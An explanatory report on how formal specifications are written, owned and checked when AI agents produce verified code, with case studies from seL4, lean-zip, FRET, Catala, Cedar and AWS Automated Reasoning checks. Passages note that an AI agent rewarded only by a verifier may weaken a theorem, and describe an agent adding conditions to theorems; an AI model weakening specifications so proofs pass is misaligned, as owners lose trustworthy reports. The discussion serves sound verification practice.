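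The two authors also need a common vocabulary. If one writes −1 for "not found" and the other uses the array's length, as the Iowa course notes do, somebody must supply a rule that translates between them, and that rule becomes part of the trusted base. For a system that stores data, the rule must link whole internal states. If one specification describes a collection as a sorted list and the other as a set, the rule would link each list to the set with the same elements. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), the condition to prove is that whenever two states are linked and the implementation can take a step, the specification has a step with the same result that leads to linked states. A rule that links nothing would satisfy this condition, so the proof must also show that the starting states are linked.

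Agreeing on names and types beforehand avoids the translation but can conceal differences. Hall and Eiers gave every draft the same 85 variables. When they planted a fault in each requirement, one of the 64 faults went unnoticed because those variables could not express the difference. Types can also change a formula's meaning. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and this spoiled several of CLEVER's references. If both authors must use the same unsuitable type, they may make the same mistake.

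### When a second specification is worth the cost

Producing a second specification is now cheap. In the audit, Claude's median cost was $0.25 for drafting and $1.17 for attempting a proof, although attempts that ran out of time cost about $11. The owner's time is the larger burden. Claude's guided run left 105 of 161 comparisons without a proof of equivalence, and in a real project somebody would have to decide what to do about each one. At ten minutes each, that would take 17.5 hours. Claude attributed 70 of the 105 cases to an error in the reference, so the owner would spend about 15 minutes for each error found. That is worthwhile for software whose failure would be expensive, but not for a script that somebody will use once.

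The benefit of a second specification depends on how much the request leaves to interpretation. Thakur and colleagues left out an exercise that asks for an MD5 checksum, a standard digital fingerprint of a file, partly because its specification would have to spell out the exact computation. A second author would copy the same published standard and could catch copying mistakes, but testing against a few known checksums would catch most of them with less work. A rule about refunds or access to patient records leaves much more to interpretation, so two authors are more likely to interpret it differently in ways that matter to the owner.

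The value of the comparison also depends on who writes the second draft, because another run of the same model will tend to repeat the first draft's omissions. Before requesting a second draft, the owner should write down a few inputs with their correct outputs, including an empty input and one with repeated values. The owner can then check both specifications against these examples, which may expose an error they share.

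If the owner can make only one further check, the best choice depends on the likely fault. If the English is precise but the formula may be too loose, a certificate of strength or weakness is better, because it would expose specification A even if both authors had written it. If the English is vague, a second specification is better, because B and D would both receive a strength certificate. Another advantage of a second specification is that the owner can compare it with the first before the proving agent has written any code.

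## How verification teams divide the work

CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, divides AI-assisted verification into separate jobs. AI writes the code and the proofs, people decide what to prove and notice bad specifications, and Lean checks the proofs. These jobs were harder to separate before AI did the proving. In seL4, one of the best-documented projects of that period, the people who wrote the proofs also wrote the specification, and the proof work led to hundreds of changes to it.

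### Two teams and one kernel

seL4 is the operating-system kernel that Kleppmann uses to show what proofs cost before AI. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who built and verified it, described the work in 2009. A design team wrote a working prototype in Haskell, a language that both operating-system developers and proof engineers could read. A tool translated the prototype into the proof assistant Isabelle, and the design team rewrote it by hand in C for speed. Meanwhile, a verification team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel must do. That team then proved that the prototype refines the abstract specification and that the C code refines the prototype.

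The abstract specification is deliberately loose. It lets the scheduler, which decides what runs next, pick any ready task or leave the processor idle. A kernel that always idled would satisfy that rule, just as a search that always returns −1 satisfies specification A. But the C code must also refine the prototype, which contains the exact rule for choosing a task, so a kernel that always idled could not be proved correct.

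| Work | Team | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Verification | 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype, including design | Design | About 2 person-years |
| C code | Design | About 2 person-months |
| Proofs specific to seL4 | Verification | 11 person-years |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | Verification | 9 person-years |

Langley (2026) says in *We have proof automation now* that proving takes about ten times as long as design and implementation, which roughly matches these figures. The specification took little effort by comparison, but the first of the two proofs led to about 300 changes to the abstract specification the verification team had written, and 200 to the translated prototype. About half of the changes dealt with bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier.

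An integrity check like Comparator would have rejected all 300 changes to the specification. In seL4 these changes were a normal part of the work. The verification team discussed changes to the code with the designers, who could predict the effect on performance. The team also had little to gain from a weaker theorem, because it wanted to convince other people that the kernel worked. An AI agent rewarded only by the verifier has neither of these restraints.

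The second proof exposed 144 more defects in the C code, and the team made another 54 changes to make the proof easier. None of the defects was in an algorithm, because the C code followed a detailed design that the first proof had already tested. The finished proof still assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct.

### Railway software and the track data it relies on

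Railway engineers used a method called B, in which a team writes the specification as an abstract mathematical model and refines it in steps until a translator can turn the last version into ordinary code. Each step creates proof obligations. When the prover fails to prove one, the engineer has to decide whether the prover needs help, the refinement is wrong or the model is wrong.

The best-known example is the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998. Matra Transport wrote its safety software for the city's transport operator. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created B, later reported that the model had 115,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada code, and produced 27,800 proof obligations. A tool proved all but 8.1% of them automatically. People proved the other 2,250 or so in 7.1 person-months, or roughly 15 per person per working day.

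A railway project had so little proving left to do by hand that it had less need for a large proof team than seL4 did. The engineers dropped unit tests, which try each part of a program separately, and kept tests of the whole system. But no proof obligation covered the first step, from written requirements to the abstract model, so people had to check it by reading. Railway standards, like those for aviation, require some of the checkers to be independent.

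The proofs also depended on facts about each railway. The control software for the San Juan metro in Puerto Rico, which Siemens installed, was correct only if the description of the track had certain properties. Michael Leuschel and colleagues reported in 2009 that Siemens's proof tool ran out of memory on about 80 of these properties. Engineers had to check those by hand, which took about a person-month. The researchers' own tool checked all 300 or so properties in 17 minutes and found the same faults. Someone has to repeat the check whenever the track changes, even if the software and its proofs stay the same.

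### Who chooses the properties when AI writes the proofs

The lean-zip library, Kim Morrison's conversion of zlib to Lean, reversed the usual order of work by starting with the program and specifying it afterward. According to de Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Claude wrote the program first and then checked it with zlib's existing tests. The theorems came next, followed by work on a faster version and a proof that it matches the first. Claude also chose at least one of the specification's conditions, the one-gibibyte limit on data size. CC counts about 660 sessions with Claude and 653 merged changes between February and April 2026.

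The main theorem, that decompression undoes compression, is a natural choice and easy to understand. But it would hold even if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. It also covers only files that lean-zip compressed, whereas most files a user opens come from other programs. The tests were meant to catch both kinds of failure. The library also has proofs about parts of the compression format and its checksum.

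The F* handbook instead advises people to design the abstractions on which a system rests, partly so that agents can work well and partly so that people can understand the result. An abstraction is a simple description that hides the details of the code. For a garbage collector, which reclaims memory that a program has stopped using, it might be a set of objects with links between them. The owner could require that every object the program can still reach survives with its contents unchanged. That requirement is a few lines long, while the agent-written proof is more than 100,000. The owner would also have to require the collector to reclaim some memory, because a collector that never freed any would meet the first requirement.

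The F* group tested how its two large systems worked with unverified software. It tested its garbage collector with the compiler and runtime of OCaml 4.14.0, and its TLS code by connecting to OpenSSL. These tests matter because a model of the outside program can be wrong. A collector could be correct for the objects in its model and still fail if OCaml laid out objects differently.

Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem needed specifications for 123 libraries in their October 2026 project, too many for people to write one at a time. They started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library unusual data and check for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says a tool automatically converted existing tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no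 input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure.

Two groups chose the properties. Whoever wrote a fuzz test had decided which functions it would call, usually without a proof in mind. The project team decided what counted as a failure and set the size limit. This left Claude little room to pick an easy target. A function that no fuzz test calls would get no guarantee. The specification also left out much of each library's purpose, since memory-safe code can still return wrong answers. The zlib code in the Linux kernel was an exception, because Claude also proved that it follows the published standard for the format.

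Theorem had already used a similar idea to translate programs from the proof assistant Rocq to Lean. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a "task-level specification generator". People define the generator once for a whole kind of task, and it then supplies the specification for each program. The company reports that this was 350 times faster than verifying the translations by hand. Reviewing the generator takes the same effort however many programs it serves, but a mistake in it would weaken every specification it produces. An owner would do well to run the search for useless programs on a sample of the results.

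Some fields already have standard properties to prove. For Signal, Chaudhuri and colleagues proved cryptographic goals such as forward secrecy, which means that stealing today's keys does not expose yesterday's messages. In other fields, the designers have to choose the properties. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* names one main property for its blockchain, that any transaction the network accepts can pay at least its fees when it runs. Proving this for a model of the design took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. The company would now expect AI agents to do more than 95% of the proof. But the agents could not have identified fees as the main concern, because only somebody who knew the design would have seen that one of its exceptions, which lets some accounts dip into a protected balance, put the fees at risk.

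### The overflow beneath lean-zip

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment that tested how far lean-zip's guarantees reached. A researcher deleted the theorems and documentation from a copy of the library and gave the rest to a Claude agent with standard bug-finding tools. The researcher did not tell the agent that the code had been verified, in case it gave up early. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzing programs ran the code nearly 106 million times. They found no memory errors in the library's own code, but they found two faults, one in the Lean runtime underneath it and one in an unverified part of the library.

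The runtime is the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, it reserved n + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. A 64-bit number wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so for a request of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes the sum was 23. The runtime reserved about 23 bytes, and the program then read file data into that space as if the space were enormous, which could overwrite adjacent memory. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes could trigger the fault by listing the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1. When the account appeared, every released version of Lean 4 had the fault and a fix was awaiting approval.

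The other fault was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems about it. The code tried to allocate as much memory as the file's header specified, without checking that figure against the size of the file. A tiny file whose header specified several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashed the program. The standard `unzip` tool checks the figure first.

The two faults were connected, because the missing check also let the first file reach the runtime. If lean-zip's specification had required the archive reader to reject impossible sizes, neither file would have harmed lean-zip. The runtime fault could still have affected other Lean programs, since the runtime is part of the trusted base of every compiled Lean program. Lean-zip's owner could only have reported that fault, because the runtime belongs to Lean's developers.

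The clean result for the rest of the code is better evidence for Lean as a programming language than for lean-zip's theorems. Lean rules out many memory errors even in code without proofs, and the unverified archive reader contained no memory error of its own. This kind of fuzzing mainly detects crashes, so it provides little evidence about whether the data comes back intact, which is what the main theorem covers.

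### When the proof shows that the specification is wrong

In CC's table, people are responsible for noticing a bad specification. In practice, whoever is doing the proof tends to notice first. Langley describes spending hours on a proof before realising that the statement was false. The seL4 verification team must have run into this often, given how many of its changes dealt with bugs. A second team can also find what the first one missed. De Moura reports that a group at the National University of Singapore discovered an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification while verifying Rabia, a protocol by which computers reach agreement. Two separate tools had failed to reveal the inconsistency.

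An AI agent that makes such a discovery may simply change the statement. *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), from UW PLSE, a programming-languages group at the University of Washington, describes an agent that was proving theorems from the author's own paper. While checking the agent's work, the author noticed that it had added conditions to some of the theorems, and asked whether it could remove them. The agent tried to prove that the extra conditions followed from the original ones. This is the right repair when it works, because a condition that follows from the others can be removed without weakening the theorem. Sometimes the agent got stuck, went back to its last stable version and asked whether the author really wanted the proof.

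Other added conditions should stay. The Clean project, which CC also describes, verifies circuits that calculate with remainders after division by a prime number p. One circuit splits numbers into bytes, and its proof works only if p is greater than 2¹⁶ + 2⁸. With a smaller prime, large values could wrap around, and tests on small values would not reveal the problem. The condition appears in the circuit's type, so nobody can use the circuit without showing that their prime is large enough.

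lean-zip's size limit falls somewhere between these two cases. CC quotes a related theorem for the raw compressed format in which the fixed number has gone. It covers any data smaller than a maximum that the caller passes to the decompressor. A maximum of this kind is useful in its own right, since it protects against "zip bombs", small files that expand to fill a computer's memory. The proof needs a bound in both versions, but in the second the bound is a feature that a user might have asked for.

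In the library project, by contrast, a genuine counterexample nearly always meant that the code was wrong, because hardly anyone wants a library to crash on unusual data. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. The specification may occasionally be wrong, for example if a fuzz test calls a function in a way that its documentation forbids. Still, a proving agent has few reasons to ask for changes to generic properties such as memory safety, so they suit a frozen specification much better than the rules of a new kernel do.

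CC's division therefore holds only in part. The owner can keep sole control over changes, but much of the knowledge about which changes are needed comes from the proof. Formal approval need not add much work, either. If an owner had spent 15 minutes on each of seL4's 300 changes, the total would have been 75 hours, or about two working weeks, compared with 11 person-years of proof. But an agent can now finish a proof in days, so two weeks of waiting for answers could take longer than the proof.

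### Sign-off and maintenance

Nobody can approve everything that agents now produce. CC reports 200 to 600 code changes a day in evm-asm, an AI-driven project that has proved more than 52 instructions of the Ethereum blockchain's virtual machine. Reading them at one minute each would take 3 hours 20 minutes to 10 hours a day. Neither CC nor de Moura says who approved lean-zip's 653 merged changes, or whether anyone reviewed changes to the theorems separately from changes to the proofs.

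Sign-off is manageable if people approve only the statements that matter in the final result. Chaudhuri and colleagues accept a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification, so nobody has to approve the proof itself. Software goals seldom fit on one line, but in an extreme case from mathematics, Anthropic staff wrote only the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Claude agents wrote and checked the intermediate statements.

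Some useful work needs no sign-off on a specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 model one of the company's software kits in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, another formal language. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and timing faults. A programmer can confirm a bug by looking at the code, even if the formal model that revealed it was poor. Tolmach and Klaus point out that such a run does not establish that the code is correct. They work for a company that sells verification, but they are right about this, because nobody had decided what "correct" meant.

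Once a system is in use, engineers must work out which proofs still apply after each change. In seL4, a new system call that combined existing ones took a day to design and build and less than a week to verify. A change to how the kernel handles replies between programs affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it disrupted assumptions used throughout the proof. Proof engineers used to organise their proofs carefully to limit how much a change would break. Langley expects AI to make that less necessary, since an agent can write a new proof where a person would have had to repair the old one.

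Teams still need to track what each proof covers, even when proofs take little effort to produce. OpenNET reports that the library proofs concern code compiled for RISC-V processors, while most desktop computers and phones use other kinds. Such a proof does not carry over to a new version of the library, or to the same version built with a different compiler. A proof about repaired code also does not protect users until the library's maintainers accept and release the repair. An agent can redo the proof for each new build without asking anyone, as long as the specification stays the same. If a new version adds a function, somebody has to write a fuzz test that calls it, or the next proof will pass without covering it.

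## Languages for specifications owned by domain experts

A programmer can write a fuzz test without knowing any logic, and a tool can turn it into a specification. The people who know how a tax exemption or a runway alert should work often know neither logic nor programming. They can still own a formal specification if they understand it well enough to reject it when it's wrong, and several languages are designed to make that possible.

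A controlled natural language is a restricted form of a language such as English, in which every permitted sentence has one formal meaning. A program translates each sentence by rule, so the same sentence always produces the same formula. If a sentence is outside the grammar, the program reports an error instead of guessing its meaning.

Ordinary prose has no such fixed meaning when an AI translates it, as Hall and Eiers found with the hemodialysis requirements. Prose is easier to write, but the specification's owner has to check the formula the AI produces as well as the words.

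A policy language is a small programming language for one kind of decision, such as who may open a file. People who write policies in it are writing code and have to learn its rules, even if its keywords are English.

### One requirement in FRET

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) is a free program that translates a controlled language called FRETISH into temporal logic, which describes how conditions change over time. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, used it on 21 requirements from the aerospace company RTX for an aircraft that taxis, takes off and lands by itself. One requirement concerned runway incursions, in which something is on the runway that should not be there. A detector had to notice any incursion "before 10 time units", with a probability above 99.99%. In FRETISH,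 with one variable renamed for clarity, this becomes:

```
whenever incursion RunwayIntrusionDetector shall
with probability > 0.9999 within 10 ticks
satisfy incursionDetected
```

FRET divides the sentence into fields.

| Field | Text in this requirement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | None | The requirement applies in every mode of operation |
| Condition | whenever incursion | It applies at every moment when there is an incursion |
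| Component | RunwayIntrusionDetector | This part of the system is responsible |
| Shall | shall | The sentence is a requirement |
| Probability | with probability > 0.9999 | The response must be at least this reliable |
| Timing | within 10 ticks | The response must come by the tenth tick |
| Response | satisfy incursionDetected | This must become true |

Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. The combination of the other fields selects one of 560 templates, and FRET fills in the names and numbers:

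P≥1 [ G ( incursion ⇒ P>0.9999 [ F≤10 incursionDetected ] ) ]

The innermost part, F≤10, means "at some point between now and 10 ticks from now". The P in front of it requires this to happen with probability above 0.9999. The arrow means "if … then", and G means "at every moment". The outer P requires the whole statement to hold with probability 1.

Writing the requirement in FRETISH settled whether a detection at exactly the tenth tick satisfies it. The English phrase "before 10 time units" could exclude that detection, but the formula accepts it. The English version of another RTX requirement gave the required probability as "greater than 0.99%", a threshold of less than one in a hundred, while the FRETISH version has 0.9999.

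The templates are part of the trusted base, because most users can't check the formulas. Mavridou and colleagues tested theirs automatically and found a subtle mistake in an early version. A requirement limited to one mode, such as landing, had no effect if the system never left that mode. Correcting the mistake fixed every requirement that used the affected templates. If an AI translates each sentence separately, there is no single place to make such a fix.

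An AI can also translate prose into FRETISH first and then into logic. Mavridou and colleagues found that this gave more accurate formulas than translating prose directly into logic. They give no figures of their own but cite another study in which an intermediate language improved correctness by 18% to 43%. The expert can also read the FRETISH version before it is translated into logic.

### Catala puts code beside the law

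Lawyers already have an authoritative text, so rewriting it in restricted English would give them a second text to keep consistent with the first. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language that keeps the statute and the code in the same file, with each paragraph of law followed immediately by its implementation. The language is meant for laws that describe a calculation, such as those on taxes and benefits.

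Their main example is Section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people leave the profit from selling their home out of their taxable income. One paragraph limits the exclusion to $250,000, and a later one raises the limit to $500,000 for certain couples who file together. In shortened form, the code is:

```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap
under condition paragraph_A_applies
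consequence equals $500,000
```

The word `exception` gives the second definition priority when its condition holds. Without it, both definitions would apply to such a couple, and the program would stop with an error. Statutes usually give a general rule first and the exceptions later, and the code follows the same order, so a lawyer can compare the two in sequence.

Merigoux and colleagues expect a programmer to write the Catala code while a lawyer answers questions and reviews it. In interviews at a French administration, they had learned that lawyers there rewrote the statute as a detailed prose description, and programmers worked from that, often without looking at the law. The description left so much unclear that the programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers.

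For Section 121, the code had to make explicit that "2 years" means 730 days and that the periods of owning the home and living in it need not overlap. Four two-hour sessions covered about 15% of the section.

The researchers also coded the French family benefits, which are set out in 27 articles of law and various orders. Their results matched the official online simulator's on their test cases. They then read the simulator's source code and found a bug that the tests had missed. The law exempts families with one child in overseas territories from an income cap, but the simulator's code did not. Its developers fixed the bug. *Closing the Loop* (2026) says the bug was in the benefit agency's production software, but the original paper reports it in OpenFisca, the open-source project behind the simulator.

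Programmers make many such choices without anyone noticing. *Rules, Computation and Politics* describes how researchers rebuilt the calculation of French housing benefits without access to the agency's code, and interviewed the officials who write the law. The researchers found that developers had made parts of the law less precise, simplified them or left them hidden. How a rule is read can also decide who holds power. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), competing readings of Italy's electoral law lead to different deputies being elected when applied to the 2022 votes.

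Catala lets a lawyer see each choice next to the statutory words it interprets. The choices may still be wrong, since any translation of a statute into code is an interpretation, as *CUTECat* (2024) points out. The French tax administration has since used Catala for parts of its tax law, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

### What a Cedar policy allows

Cedar is a policy language from Amazon for deciding who may do what in an application. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, use the example of a musician who shares a new album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. The policy for downloads has three rules:

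```
permit (principal, action == Action::"downloadTrack", resource)
when { resource.album.band.members.contains(principal) };

permit (principal, action == Action::"downloadTrack", resource)
when { principal.isProducer };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"downloadTrack", resource)
when { resource.underEmbargo };
```

The principal is the person making the request, and the resource is the track. Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. It denies everything else.

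Suppose somebody edits the policy, and the owner wants to know whether the new version allows more than the old one. Cedar's analysis tool converts both versions into logic and asks a solver to find a request r such that

the new version allows r, and the old version does not.

If no such request exists, the new version allows nothing extra. Swapping the versions and searching again shows whether the new version denies anything the old one allowed. If neither search finds a request, the two versions are equivalent. This resembles checking refinement in both directions, but it compares sets of permitted requests instead of sets of permitted outputs.

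Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule and checked the result against what the requirements allowed. The solver returned a request in which a producer who was not a member of the band downloaded a track under embargo. A musician can decide whether that request should succeed without reading any Cedar code.

The solver can in principle settle every such comparison, which is not true of specifications in Lean. *Cedar* (2024) explains that the designers restricted the language so that its policies translate into a logic that a solver can always decide.

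Comparing two policies shows how they differ, but not whether either is right. The policy above has a fault that comparing it with an identical draft would not reveal. "The producer" presumably means the producer of this album, but `principal.isProducer` is true of any producer. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote that condition from the English, and an AI reviewer approved it. Mistakes about what to represent may be more common than mistakes in logic. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) cites a study of AI-written formal versions of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, in which most failures were mistakes about what to represent.

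The AutoCedar system separates writing the specification for these policies from writing the policies themselves. An AI proposes a short condition for each sentence of the requirements, and a reviewer, human or AI, approves or rejects each one. A program combines the approved conditions into a target, which specifies requests that the policy must allow and requests that it must deny. An AI then writes the policy, and it can't change the target.

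In 200 test cases with a known correct policy, AutoCedar produced an equivalent policy in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs did not finish. The remaining 19 policies passed verification but were wrong. The fault in all 19 was in the target, so better proving would not have prevented these errors, though a better reviewer might have.

### An AI drafts the rules and an expert approves them

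Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with a company's own rules. A customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and an AI turns it into variables and formal rules. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models translate the exchange into values for those variables, and a solver checks the values against the rules.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this example of a rule:

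```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12))
    eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

The rule means that a full-time employee with more than 12 months of service is eligible for parental leave. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* uses the same rule. It also gives, as an example of clear source text, a sentence that makes full-time employees with "at least 12 months" of service eligible. AWS doesn't present the rule as a translation of that sentence, but if it were, an employee with exactly 12 months of service would qualify under the handbook and not under the rule, and whoever approved the rule would have to notice the difference.

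The rule also works in only one direction. Suppose the chatbot tells an employee with three months of service that they are eligible. The employee doesn't meet the rule's condition, so the rule neither supports nor contradicts the answer. With no other rule about eligibility, the product would report the answer as "satisfiable" (it could be true or false) instead of "invalid". Most people would read the handbook sentence as excluding everyone else, but somebody has to add that as a second rule. Specification A for the array search has the same kind of gap.

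AWS produces a "fidelity report" to help people check the rules. It splits the document into numbered statements, links each one to the rules based on it, and scores how completely and accurately the rules represent the document. AWS suggests showing the report to the experts who wrote the document, so they can confirm its meaning "without needing to read the formal logic rules directly". It also advises customers to inspect the rules themselves for gaps and contradictions.

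The AI then writes the formal specification, and the experts write the handbook. The company can still be the specification owner if it alone can approve and change the rules. But an expert who sees only that a sentence is linked to a rule has not approved details such as whether the rule requires "at least 12" or "more than 12", and is relying on the AI's account of its own translation.

Other aids also come from AI. AWS lets customers use a language model to rewrite a difficult document as if-then rules before uploading it, but tells them to compare the result with the original. Since November 2025, the product has also generated test questions and answers from the uploaded document, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation*. If the AI misread a sentence when it wrote the rule, it may misread it again when it writes the test. Experts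 would learn more from questions they wrote themselves, including one about an employee with exactly 12 months of service.

Some systems do not require a domain expert to approve the specification. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes one in which an AI drafts Cedar policies from an AI agent's instructions, and a parser and a second AI check the policies.

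### How well experts notice mistakes

Merigoux and colleagues tested whether lawyers could review Catala code. They showed part of the Section 121 code to 18 law students in France, none of whom had programmed before. The code contained a planted error, a "less than or equal to" sign changed to "greater than or equal to". After a two-hour session that included 15 minutes of questions and answers, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of those seven had spotted the error.

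The researchers found this very encouraging, and it may be for beginners reading foreign tax law. But as a test of whether readers can be relied on to approve code, the result is worrying, because the other five would have approved code that reversed a comparison. The study was small, and the researchers say it lacked scientific rigour. Practising tax lawyers with some training might do better.

Experts' contribution is clearer when they discuss a specification with engineers. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2025) describes work with Collins Aerospace on an aircraft engine controller. The company supplied 14 requirements in English. Discussions with its experts and a study of 20 test cases added 28 that were more detailed, for a total of 42 in FRETISH. At RTX, checking that the 21 formal requirements had the intended meaning took about 30 hours of discussion,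 or nearly an hour and a half each. RTX's experts also knew formal logic, so their success is little evidence of how people who don't know it would do.

Experts may find it easier to judge what a specification allows than to judge its text. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that computes which requests a policy permits and describes them in readable form. A language model simplifies the description, and the tool discards any simplification that departs too far from the exact result. In a user study, the tool raised accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest task. The paper also reports that language models explained policies fluently but unreliably, so the exact calculation behind the description matters.

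Vatsa, Shome and colleagues asked 14 people to compare AutoCedar's policies with directly generated ones on particular access requests. The participants preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. The study did not have them approve the conditions from which AutoCedar builds its target, so it doesn't show whether people would catch the mistakes that caused the 19 wrong policies.

### Familiar words with unfamiliar meanings

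An owner may misunderstand a sentence in a controlled language without realizing it, whereas an owner who can't read a formula knows that they can't.

In FRETISH, "upon" and "whenever" have different meanings. Suppose an incursion lasts 30 ticks, and the detector reports it once, at the third tick. If the requirement begins with "upon", the detector has to respond only to the start of the incursion, so one report is enough. If it begins with "whenever", each tick of the incursion requires a detection within the next 10 ticks, so the detector fails.

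Leaving out a field can matter even more. One of the engine requirements reads, in simplified form, "if there are sensor faults and the engine is tracking pilot commands, the controller shall satisfy the control objectives". It gives no timing, so FRET assumes "eventually". A controller that failed for an hour and then recovered would satisfy it, but an engineer would probably expect the objectives to hold throughout. Of the 42 engine requirements, 14 had "eventually" as their timing, whether stated or assumed.

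Another example is the FRETISH requirement for a lung ventilator, "when off System shall after 15 minutes satisfy !resumeVentilation", where the exclamation mark means "not". By the definition of "after" that Mavridou and colleagues give, it requires `resumeVentilation` to be true for the whole 15 minutes and false at the next time unit, and it requires nothing later than that. Yet it looks like a ban on resuming ventilation once the machine has been off for 15 minutes.

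FRET shows a written explanation and a diagram of each requirement, and a simulator lets users try sequences of events. RTX's team found the explanations and the simulator very helpful and said the language takes little time to learn, but that conditions and modes have subtleties a beginner would not guess from the English. An owner should therefore approve a few simulated cases along with the sentence, such as one in which the detector reports an incursion only once.

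### Requirements that these languages cannot express

Each of these languages covers a limited subject. FRETISH has no way to write "for every" or "there exists", so it cannot express specification C for the array search, which allows the function to return −1 only if no index holds x. The engine team had to use a naming convention to refer to all the sensors at once. After excluding probabilistic requirements that needed a different kind of logic, Mavridou and colleagues could express 334 of the remaining 391, or 85%. AutoCedar's generated vocabularies covered 270 of 316 requests drawn from real requirements documents, also 85%.

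A requirement in one of these languages may need another translation before a proving agent can use it. FRET does not produce Dafny contracts, so when Farrell and colleagues verified software for a robotic arm that grasps spent rocket stages, they wrote the preconditions and postconditions by hand from the FRETISH requirements. Somebody who understands both languages has to check that translation, or the agent may prove something the expert never approved.

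Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that formal languages lose the differences between "may", "must" and "should", along with permissions, defaults and exceptions. AWS's guide gives an example that suits its product poorly: "Eligible employees may apply for parental leave subject to manager approval." The sentence gives employees a right to apply and managers a power to refuse, and a single true-or-false variable for eligibility can't represent both.

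"Should" is harder still, because it allows exceptions for good reasons, while a verifier can only accept or reject. The owner can turn "should" into "must", list the acceptable exceptions, or leave the requirement out of the formal text. Each choice changes the meaning, so the owner has to make it, not the AI that translates the sentence.

The criticism does not fully apply to some of these languages. Catala was designed around defaults and exceptions, and Cedar's `permit` expresses a permission directly. *Closing the Loop* proposes extending Catala with operators for obligation and permission. But even a perfect translation of "the agency may waive the fee" would leave the decision to an official, so a program would have no single correct output to compute. For that reason, Merigoux and colleagues limit Catala to laws that leave little to human judgement.

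Xie and colleagues instead keep the rules in English and use a language model to look for contradictions. They divided OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, into 405 rules. The language model flagged 13 possible conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five. In one, a user asks for comments to be added to code that contains a syntax error. One rule requires leaving the rest of the code unchanged, and another requires code that runs.

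This finds faults in the text that a formal translation might have hidden, and OpenAI's staff responded positively to the reports. But eight of the 13 reports did not hold up, and no verifier can check a program against an English sentence. A requirement that depends on "should" can stay in prose, as long as a person judges whether the program meets it and nobody counts it as proved.

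## What people still have to write and check

A requirement that depends on "should" needs a person's judgement, but people still have work to do even when the specification is fully formal. The table divides that work into five jobs, using the array search as the example. The predicate FirstMatch expresses specification B. The third column lists what tools can often, but not always, check.

| Job | In the array search | What a machine can often check | What takes someone who knows the intent |
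|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what matters | Finding x, and perhaps finding it quickly | Little, though an AI can suggest properties | Which properties the users depend on |
| Stating it | Writing A, B or C | Whether some program can meet it, and whether it allows more than one output | Whether every output it allows is acceptable |
| Reading the definitions | Finding out what FirstMatch means | Whether a definition has changed, and how it treats given examples | Whether it means what its name suggests |
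| Judging assumptions | Assuming that nothing else changes the array during the search | Whether the proof uses the assumption, and whether a test violates it | Whether it will hold in use |
| Approving changes | Replacing B with C | Whether the new version is weaker | Whether to accept it |

Choosing what matters can involve many decisions. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Somebody has to decide whether to prove that the queue never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that it never gets stuck. The proof also depends on whether the computer can run out of memory and whether a function that the queue calls may call the queue back. Two teams could answer these questions differently and both produce valid proofs.

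Sometimes the theorem leaves out a requirement that matters. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's AI-written Lean proof of a result about packing spheres. Mathematicians who were already formalising the same result wanted code that others could build on, and they found it easier to throw the AI's code away than to clean it up. Lean had accepted the proof, but the theorem did not require the code to be reusable.

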